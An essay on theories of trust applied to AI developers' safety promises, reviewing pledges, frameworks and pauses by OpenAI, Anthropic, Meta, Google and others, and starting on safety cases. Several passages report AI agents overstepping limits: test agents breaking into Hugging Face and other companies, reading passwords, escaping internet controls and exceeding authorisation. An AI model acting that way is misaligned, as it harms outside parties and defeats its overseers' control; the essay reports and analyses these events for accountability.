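Suppose a developer announces that it will not release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, even if a rival releases one first. Outsiders can't test the model and won't be present when the company decides whether to release it. Whether they should believe the announcement depends partly on what trust is, and philosophers who disagree about that would tell the public to look for different evidence.

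### Good will, self-interest and commitment

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In her view, trust differs from mere reliance because we expect good will from the people we trust. A shopkeeper can rely on customers not to steal because they know they are being filmed, without expecting good will from them. On this account, the public should look for signs that a company's leaders care what happens to strangers, or at least check that there are no signs they don't. A sign of such care would be a company warning a competitor's customers about a danger nobody else had noticed.

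Few people can judge the feelings of an executive they have never met, and the executive may leave. Good will can also lead someone to do more than we asked. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. She may be kind, but the parents trusted her only to look after their child. Similarly, people who trust a developer to keep its models secure have not given it permission to remake the economy for their benefit.

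The political scientist Russell Hardin thought self-interest could replace good will as a basis for trust. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition of this "encapsulated interest" from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): I trust you because you value our relationship and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. On this view, the public would ask what a developer stands to lose by letting people down. A company that hopes to sell software to a hospital for ten years has a reason not to endanger the hospital. It has less reason to consider a farmer who will never be a customer, unless her government can withhold something the company wants, such as contracts or permission to build data centres.

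That reason lasts only as long as the company needs other people. Executives who believed their next model would put them beyond the reach of customers and governments would have no relationship left to protect, just when the danger was greatest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises another problem through the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He maintains the relationship by hiding his motive, and the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew it. A developer could likewise keep the public's cooperation by concealing a risk, which may be cheaper than removing it.

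Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, argued that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and that they will do it, whether from good will, self-interest or any other motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a man who always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges how much he will eat. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but she has no complaint if he finishes everything one day, unless he had promised to feed her. They need not have made the commitment to the person who trusts them. If a friend has promised a girl that they will take her home from a party, her mother can trust the friend to do it, and the public can likewise trust a developer to keep a commitment it made to a government.

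Outsiders will find Hawley's account the easiest to use, because they can examine a developer's promises more easily than its intentions. They also have to look at how those promises are worded, since a company that promises to release its models "responsibly" has committed itself to very little.

Commitments can conflict, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Andrew Kirton's example of a sailor in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling. The rescuers saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed. Similarly, people who trust a developer's managers to hold back a dangerous model may be trusting them to disregard what they promised investors.

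### Looking for trustworthiness

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the House of Lords, thinks that public debate concentrates too much on how to increase trust. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she says, "Trustworthiness is more important than trust." A company can win more trust through advertising without becoming any safer. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill points out that 50,000 people who buy the same biscuits can all be wrong about them, and that professional investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

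O'Neill advises judging people's competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", a phrase quoted in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's assessment of university research. For example, in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) says she might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, a developer may be excellent at protecting customers' data but poor at containing a model that looks for ways out of its test environment.

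Untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, as O'Neill notes, so evidence that a dishonest company could produce as easily as an honest one is weak. Other people's praise is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman recalls how graduate students' reputations at Columbia University in the early 1950s would rise mysteriously and then crash. The professors had little contact with students and relied on one another's judgement, so each took a colleague's praise as independent confirmation of his own. The reputation collapsed when one of them saw some disappointing work. Investors, journalists and other companies can build up a developer's reputation in the same way, so one honest look at how its staff handled an alarm may be better evidence than all their praise.

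### How sure the public would need to be

Coleman treats trust as a bet. In his main example, a Norwegian shipowner called Hambros, a London bank, on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship until it received £200,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract, although the bank could lose the whole sum and would gain only some future business.

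On average, a bet like this pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

where p is the chance that the other person honours the trust, G is the gain if they do and L is the loss if they don't. Suppose the shipowner's future business was worth £2,000 to Hambros. The possible loss was then 100 times the gain, so the manager had to be more than 99% sure of getting the money back.

| Loss compared with gain | p must be more than |
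|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 90.9% |
| 100 times | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 1 million times | 99.9999% |

If a broken promise would harm the public 1,000 times as much as a kept one would benefit it, people need to be about 99.9% sure that the developer will keep its word. A good record can hardly make them that sure. Even if every promise were equally hard to keep, a developer would have to keep about 3,000 in a row before people could be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than one in 1,000. The promises that matter most will also be harder to keep than the ones before them.

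A developer could fairly answer that most broken promises would not end in disaster, so L should be the average loss from a breach. If only one breach in 100 led to a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the gain, L would be about ten times the gain, and the public would need to be only 91% sure that the developer would keep its promise. But someone would first have to show that the figure was one in 100, and the developer is badly placed to ask the public to trust its own estimate.

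### The public cannot decline the bet

Coleman assumes that people who trust someone voluntarily put something of their own at that person's disposal. The manager at Hambros, for example, could have refused. A developer, however, can endanger people who have agreed to nothing. Baier's definition of trust also includes accepting vulnerability. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explains that she didn't mean a deliberate choice like accepting an offer of marriage, so people can trust a developer without deciding to. But someone who objects to the risk and has to live with it anyway is not trusting the developer.

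O'Neill observes that people who mistrust their tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, but nobody can opt out of a public harm. When people have no choice, she says, their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they trust. Cancelling a subscription doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to catastrophic risks, so a developer can't point to its millions of users as proof that the public trusts it with those risks.

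People can still decide, through their governments, whether to accept a promise without checking it. Suppose the public gains 1 if a developer keeps its promise and loses 1,000 if it doesn't, and the chance that it keeps the promise is 99%. On average, the public loses about 9. If inspectors could prevent half of the failures, the average loss would fall to about 4, so inspections would be worth having even if they cost several times what the public stood to gain from the promise. But the public would still lose on average, so anybody free to refuse the promise should still refuse it.

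Coleman also assumes that the same person stands to gain and to lose, and that this person doesn't mind risk. His condition is based on averages, so it suits a bank that makes many loans better than a public that could lose everything at once.

People can also manipulate the numbers. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* examines network marketing, in which sellers recruit other sellers. Recruiters tell stories that make the downside of drawing in friends and family look like a benefit, and they tell themselves similar stories. An executive who talks about curing cancer makes the potential gain, G, look larger, perhaps to themselves first, without making the company any more likely to keep its word.

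Finally, trusting people can make them more trustworthy. Some parents lend a teenager the car, knowing he may misuse it, because they hope he will grow into the responsibility. A regulator might reasonably trust a developer in this way over a late report, but it would be reckless to do so over a model that could kill millions.

### Making a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling asked how people can make others believe a promise that they will later want to break. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could ruin him if he talked. Making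 himself vulnerable helps the victim because it makes his promise believable. Schelling makes the same point about companies, which would struggle to borrow money if nobody could sue them.

A developer can show that it is serious by taking on a burden that would be greater for a company that was bluffing. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A long guarantee on a car is a good signal because it costs more to a manufacturer whose cars break down. Signing a statement in favour of caution is a poor signal, since a careless company can sign it just as easily. Delaying a release is also a weak signal, even when it is expensive, because outsiders can't tell whether the company was being cautious or the model wasn't ready. Giving an outsider the test records and letting her publish what she found would be more convincing, because a company with something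 to hide has more to lose.

A developer could also give up the option of breaking its promise, for example by signing a contract that lets an outside body block a release. If its own board can easily rewrite the promise, the company has kept every option it had. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who is bound only to himself isn't bound at all, since he can release himself whenever he likes.

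Giving up options makes it harder for a developer to respond when circumstances change. One that had promised never to modify a model, for example, might be unable to fix a dangerous flaw in it. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, warns against putting care for other people on "automatic pilot", because looking after someone's welfare takes continual judgement. The best arrangement would probably allow exceptions but require someone outside the company to approve them.

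Penalties can also make a promise credible if they outweigh what the company would gain from breaking it, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The penalty should apply whenever the company breaks the promise, even if no harm follows, because after a catastrophe it may be too late to collect.

Schelling also recommended dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once and anyone who cheats early loses the benefits of the later steps. A developer could start by declaring a few training runs for inspection. The approach works badly if the last step is worth more than all the others together. Madoff, for example, honored his clients' withdrawals for years but couldn't when too many asked for their money at once.

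Baier would call most of this reliance rather than trust, because it works through fear of the consequences. The public should be content with reliance wherever that is possible. It will still need some trust for decisions that no contract covers, such as whether an engineer's manager passes on a strange test result that nobody asked about.

### Sincere developers that fail

A developer can mean well and still let people down. Baier describes a therapy exercise in which one patient says "Trust me!" and is supposed to catch another as she falls backwards. He means it, but she is too heavy and hits the floor. Similarly, nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted its test agents to attack Hugging Face, but its staff misread the warnings and the attack went ahead.

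Baier gives another example that falls between bad faith and incompetence. A woman counts on her male companion to protect her, but when angry magpies attack, he instinctively ducks behind her. He had overestimated his own courage. Executives who say they would stop training a dangerous model may be sincere and make the same mistake, because they have never had to stop with a rival a month behind and investors pressuring them.

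Coleman's p has to cover all of this. If a developer is 99.9% likely to want to keep its promise, but only 95% likely to manage it, the chance that it will is about 95%. That is far short of what the public would need if the loss were 1,000 times the gain, and better motives could hardly raise it. Penalties and costly signals mainly address weak motives. They may push a company to hire better engineers, but a fine can't make it contain a model that nobody knows how to contain. Doubts about competence call for tests, practice and safeguards that still work when one person makes a mistake.

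O'Neill considers deception much worse than honest error, and morally she is right. The difference matters less to the people who get hurt, but a great deal to whoever has to decide what to do next. Outsiders can use a company's account of an honest mistake to help fix it, but if the company lied, they have to check everything else it told them.

Baier adds that incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. She retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into a swimming pool and fails to catch him. The boy goes under, but his father pulls him out. Because the boy survives, he can forgive the mistake, and he grows up still trusting his father.

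Good intentions don't excuse a careless promise, either. Baier sets out four principles from T. M. Scanlon, whose account of promising explains why OpenAI's Charter binds the company. One forbids manipulating people by deliberately raising false expectations, and another requires us to do what we assured someone we would do. The other two are more demanding. A developer must take care not to let people form false expectations that could seriously harm them, so it shouldn't promise to contain a model until it has good reason to think it can. If it has misled people, even through carelessness, it must protect them from the resulting loss. A company that finds it can't keep a safety promise should therefore tell governments early enough for them to act.

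### Whether checking destroys trust

Someone who reads a partner's messages every night no longer trusts that partner, whatever the messages contain. Baier calls trust "an alternative to vigilance", and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that beyond some point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. A developer could argue that inspectors would damage its relations with the public and teach its staff to do only what the inspectors measure.

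O'Neill takes the second worry seriously. In her 2002 lectures she complained that British governments had imposed too many targets on teachers, doctors and police officers. Schools had reason to choose easier exams, and hospitals could shorten their waiting lists by prioritizing quick procedures over urgent ones. Pollsters meanwhile reported that trust was falling. If a regulator counted how many safety tests each model passed, developers would have the same reason to choose easy tests.

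Onora O'Neill recommends checking institutions through "intelligent accountability", in which they keep some freedom over how they work but must explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge them. For an AI developer, this might mean letting an inspector spend weeks with the test records and ask why somebody ignored an alarm, which would reveal much more than a completed checklist.

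O'Neill also thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. A developer can keep its security arrangements secret without deceiving anyone, and it can publish hundreds of pages without informing readers. She compares this sort of disclosure to the consent forms that patients sign without understanding them. Checks should give a company a reason to behave well and also give non-experts information they can use.

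Her examples favor AI companies a little too much. Most nurses and teachers want to help the people in front of them, and their mistakes rarely hurt thousands of people at once. A frontier developer has investors to satisfy and could do far more harm, so it has a weaker claim to be left alone. Most of the people it endangers also have no relationship with it that an inspector could damage.

Somebody still has to trust the inspectors, and O'Neill admits that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. It helps if the inspectors stand to lose something when they are wrong. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only their reputation when they recommend the wrong person, from guarantors such as Hambros, which had to repay an Amsterdam bank if a shipowner didn't. An insurer that agrees to pay for the damage a model causes is a guarantor, so it has a stronger reason to examine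 the model closely than an evaluator who only advises that it is safe.

### Questions to ask about a promise

1. What exactly has the company promised to do or not do, and what would count as breaking the promise?
2. Who can change the promise or make an exception, and would the public hear about it beforehand?
3. What would the company gain by breaking its word at the moment of greatest temptation, and what would it lose?
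4. Does it know how to do what it has promised, and has it ever practised?
5. Who outside the company could discover a breach, and would they discover it before anyone got hurt?
6. Has the company kept earlier promises when doing so was expensive?
7. Has it told the truth about its failures before somebody else exposed them?
8. What protection are people giving up because they believe the promise, such as a law or an inspection, and could they get it back in time if the company broke its word?

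## How developers' promises have held up

Developers have already made enough promises for outsiders to put those questions to the record.

In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg article, safety staff warned Amodei just before the launch that people might use the model to make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion, and rivals were hurrying to launch their own models. He gave the staff the time they wanted. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

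Anthropic's policy required extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make such weapons. If the company couldn't add them at once, it had to find a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing the launch. Testing delayed the model's launch by a few days at a bad moment, and we know about the delay largely because Amodei talked to Bloomberg. The delay is decent evidence that he will spend a week on testing under pressure, but it doesn't show whether he would give up a model that failed the tests, because this one passed.

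A promise is easier to check when it includes a date and a number. When California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the board of its controlling nonprofit. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, as even the hostile *OpenAI Report Card* reports. OpenAI also agreed that directors would consider only its mission when deciding safety and security matters, but people outside the boardroom can't easily tell whether they do.

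### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI added that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

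Few companies promise to help a competitor win, as OpenAI did. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes that promise and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

The clause leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares the right values and how close it is to building AGI. The words "before we do" arguably exclude every rival for as long as OpenAI believes it is ahead. The clause leaves the details to agreements with each project, so the rival would have to want the help.

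Someone could argue that OpenAI's promise now applies. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, its best public model is as capable as OpenAI's, and in June 2026 it warned that AI might be building its own successors within two years. OpenAI could answer that the warning described only a possibility, that OpenAI is just as far along, or that Anthropic doesn't have the right values. No outsider has the authority to settle the argument. OpenAI has so far given up nothing to keep the promise, and nobody can show that it has broken it.

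It is also unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the Charter's promise to stop competing. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the restructured company must publish the Charter, and the clause was still on its website in June 2026. But in April 2026, Altman set out five new principles. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that they allow for periods when OpenAI may need to work with other AGI projects on safety problems before going further, which is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes that they also put far less emphasis on AGI. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named these five principles as the ones that guide its work.

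One of the five is adaptability, which reserves the right to change course. Altman's example is GPT-2, a 2019 model whose dangers OpenAI overestimated. That is a good reason to revise rules about releasing models when the evidence changes, but not to drop the stop-and-assist clause, since nothing has happened since 2018 to make a late race towards AGI look safer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the commitment stands and to explain how it would carry it out.

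OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. In 2023 it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* found that "safely" was missing from the tax filing for 2024. The change matters more now that directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, a system modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Anthropic pledged to pause training if it couldn't provide the safeguards in time. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West summarises the pledge as a promise that if the company believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them,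 "they would stop building them".

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in stages. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level before it trained a model that needed the third, but it dropped that promise in October 2024. In May 2025, days before it first applied the third level to a model, it narrowed the security requirements to exclude theft of the model by some kinds of insider. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. It would instead publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks.

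Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. This may be true. Warning people that you won't keep a promise is also better than breaking it without notice.

Critics can reply that Anthropic already had plenty of competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so a promise to pause only when nobody is close behind would have been worth little. People who joined or praised Anthropic because it had promised more expected it to keep that promise in a race. Anthropic also gave itself a general exemption without showing that any particular delay would make people less safe.

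Some defenders say that voluntary policies were meant to test safeguards that governments could later require of everyone, not to be ironclad. California's Senate Bill 53 gives this view some support. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, making law of a practice that the companies invented. But penalizing companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker rules.

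### OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI seems to have noticed the incentive. Its main safety framework is the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the California law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two. The older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability, and to work with outsiders on tests. The newer one leaves out the duty to stop, and in it OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. The newer framework also applies largely to models that customers can use, whereas the older one covers internal models such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the older framework, but California can penalise the company only for breaking the newer one.

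The older framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's careless release. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, tell the public, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that holding back does little good once something equally dangerous is on the market. That can be right for one release, but OpenAI itself judges whether all the conditions are met, at a time when it has a commercial reason to find that they are.

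OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a model with Critical abilities would need, but had said it would do so before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking abilities, it paused some training and testing, and on 18 August it promised new safeguards and an update to its framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and soon afterwards designated Astra as Critical. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not updated the framework as of September.

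OpenAI slowed down roughly as it had said it would, but it broke its promise to write the rules first. The order matters because a company that decides what counts as safe enough when it has a finished model ready to release will be tempted to set the standard at whatever it has already done.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, provides better evidence of restraint. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a press release, but Kolter's account would be more convincing if we knew which models these were and whether the delays lasted days or months.

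### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company promised to set a limit above which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that limit. This is the closest thing to a common promise of restraint, although each company chooses its own limit.

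By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, described conditions in which they would halt development. Anthropic's revision of its framework two months later is hard to reconcile with the promise it made in Seoul. If Anthropic would now continue without adequate safeguards because a rival is close, it keeps that promise only if it counts a risk as tolerable whenever someone else is also taking it.

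Meta's wording looks the firmest. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the danger, Meta says "we will stop development". But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that could help someone make a weapon wouldn't count if a rival's model could already do the same. The framework also covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't address losing control of a model. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in a security test gave it access to the internet.

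Google DeepMind has said that its response to a model it can't make safe "may" include pausing development. It has also been slow to share safety information with the public. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google maintained that it had kept them. In September 2026 Google admitted that Gemini had hacked into three companies during tests in May. It did so after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had announced three similar break-ins on its own website in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google may not have known about its cases for long, but companies earn more credit when they disclose such incidents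 before a reporter asks.

xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and took six. The final text lists procedures that xAI "may utilize". METR found conditions in it for halting a release but none for halting development.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework on METR's list nineteen months later, a plain failure to deliver. DeepSeek didn't sign, but in December 2024 it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a domestic pledge on safety teams, testing and transparency. That pledge included no promise to halt anything. So DeepSeek hasn't broken a promise of restraint, but that is no reason to trust it more than a company that kept most of its many promises.

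### Scoring the companies

Individual cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so it helps to score every company in the same way. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this for sixteen companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. They wrote a detailed marking scheme for the eight commitments and applied it to what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

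These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't explain how would get no credit, even though there are sometimes good reasons not to explain. The eight commitments also didn't include holding a model back. A company can publish a lot and still supervise its tests badly. OpenAI got the highest score less than a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The study didn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer because none of them had made the commitments.

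The companies' reports on themselves are less useful. Anthropic keeps a web page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That wording leaves unclear which commitments it is meeting and which it is still working towards.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against racing to superintelligence, covers more companies. For its December 2025 index, outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table lists seven of these grades beside METR's findings from the same month.

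| Company | Signed in Seoul | Conditions for halting a release | Conditions for halting development | Institute's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes (before version 3.0) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework | No framework | D |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | No framework | D |

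No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute isn't neutral on that subject, and its grades mix the quality of a company's policies with whether the company follows them. Still, Meta got a D despite its firmly worded promise to stop, a warning that the wording of one clause is a poor guide to everything else a company does. Both exercises came before the events of 2026, when the two leading companies for the first time held back in ways that might have put them at a disadvantage.

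### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited July's statement on pacing for this. One of them was Roon, an anonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, who suggested that next time the companies should pause "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

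Roon's complaint also explains why the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI was concerned for people outside the company. The agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems and read its passwords, so even a company that cared only about its own property would have stopped to fix that. The pause was also short, at two weeks, and OpenAI began to roll out Astra in early September.

Later that month an agent in training got past the controls on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. This pause was broader because it also limited what OpenAI's own staff could do with the models. It would last until OpenAI, by its own judgment, was confident in some additional safeguards.

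News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had found that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. No outsider had forced the decision, and it probably cost OpenAI more than the August pause, because the company gave up sales of a finished product while it was reportedly preparing to list on the stock market.

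Commercial caution could explain OpenAI's decision almost as well. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits. OpenAI also gave up only one version, not the whole line. By the end of November it had GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for the ability to improve AI, according to Diario TI. If OpenAI published the test results for both models, outsiders could see whether it had fixed the fault or had become more willing to accept it.

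### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has been withholding models for longer, with mixed results. In April 2026 it announced that Mythos, which could find thousands of unknown security holes, was too dangerous for general release, and gave access to about forty companies. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that an unauthorised group gained access the same day through a contractor, and argues that Anthropic keeps its word when doing so costs little. Limiting Mythos to large customers was compatible with making money, and by November Anthropic was selling a version of its latest model with more safeguards to everyone.

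A developer may hold back a model for reasons other than restraint. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. To its credit, Anthropic didn't present this as a sacrifice, and said it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't mean to sell.

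Anthropic gave up more in its pauses that summer. After its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it suspended some of its training environments for several weeks while it added live monitoring and strengthened the sandboxes. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could resume that work. Fixing the criteria in advance is a good sign, because it makes it harder for a company to end a pause just because it has lost patience. But this pause, like OpenAI's in August, followed an embarrassment that any company would have wanted to fix.

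The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to explain that way, since he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

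The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic can use the idle chips for those or for serving customers. What the researchers learn during the delay may also improve the January run. Still, the delay undermines the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge, which was that pausing alone would do no good. Nine months later, it chose to delay alone while OpenAI was level with it.

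Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into making AI more capable. Safety research can start at once. The aim is to leave some time for checks before one model helps to build the next. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and he admits that 14 is much less. The two kinds of research are also hard to separate. A model that builds better tests for safety researchers may be building tools that others will use to train the next model, and only someone inside the company could tell.

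Diario TI notes that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That is honest, and it means Anthropic can end any of them without breaking a promise.

### Whether commercial motives explain the delay

Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors clearly didn't think Amodei was wasting their money. A reputation for caution helps sell AI to banks and hospitals, and strict rules might slow competitors that are less prepared for them.

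Anthropic's timing has drawn suspicion before. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The November delay is harder to explain as a way to sell shares, because Amodei announced it after the listing, when it would have helped less.

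Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He may be right, and good motives and commercial ones can favor the same decisions for years. What happens when they conflict matters more to the public. Most of the restraint so far has been short and reversible, and has required so little sacrifice that the two motives hardly conflicted.

What Anthropic does in January could be more informative. Suppose that OpenAI has released a better model by then, Anthropic's shares have fallen, and its safety staff say they need another two months. If Anthropic waits despite this pressure, its caution will be hard to explain as advertising. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard the safety work was supposed to meet, and Anthropic would be more convincing if it published that standard now.

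## What evidence could show that a model is safe enough

To judge whether Anthropic's safety work justifies starting its next training run in January, outsiders need some idea of what counts as good evidence. A developer may be able to show that a particular disaster is unlikely enough under particular conditions, but it can't prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, just as an airline can't prove that a plane will never crash.

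Engineers set out this kind of argument in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

### What the argument has to contain

"Our model is safe" is too vague for anyone to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so the company first has to say which risk it means and how much of it. Here is a better claim about an imaginary model, M:

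> Over the next six months, employees' use of M on the company's own network, with no internet access and all the listed safeguards running, has less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an event that kills 50 or more people.

This claim specifies a harm, a limit and the conditions of use. How strict the limit should be depends on how much risk is permissible, which evidence can't settle. The company then has to supply its evidence and say in advance what would overturn the conclusion. For example, it might promise to stop using M if M ever disabled a monitor.

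The conditions matter as much as the number, so if the company connects M to the internet in the third month, it needs a new safety case, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### A safety case for a model used inside the company

The company begins by listing the ways M could kill 50 people. M might break out of the network and attack hospitals. It might sabotage safety research or hide a flaw in its successor. An employee might use it to plan an attack, or a spy might steal it. Nobody can measure whether the list is complete. Before May 2026, few people would have thought of test agents turning a store of software packages into a message board.

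The company then has to examine each route. For M to cause a disaster by breaking out, it has to try, the sandbox has to fail, the monitors have to miss the attempt or catch it too late, and the attack has to kill many people.

| Premise | What the company can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| M rarely tries to break out | How often it tries in tests and in recorded use | Whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
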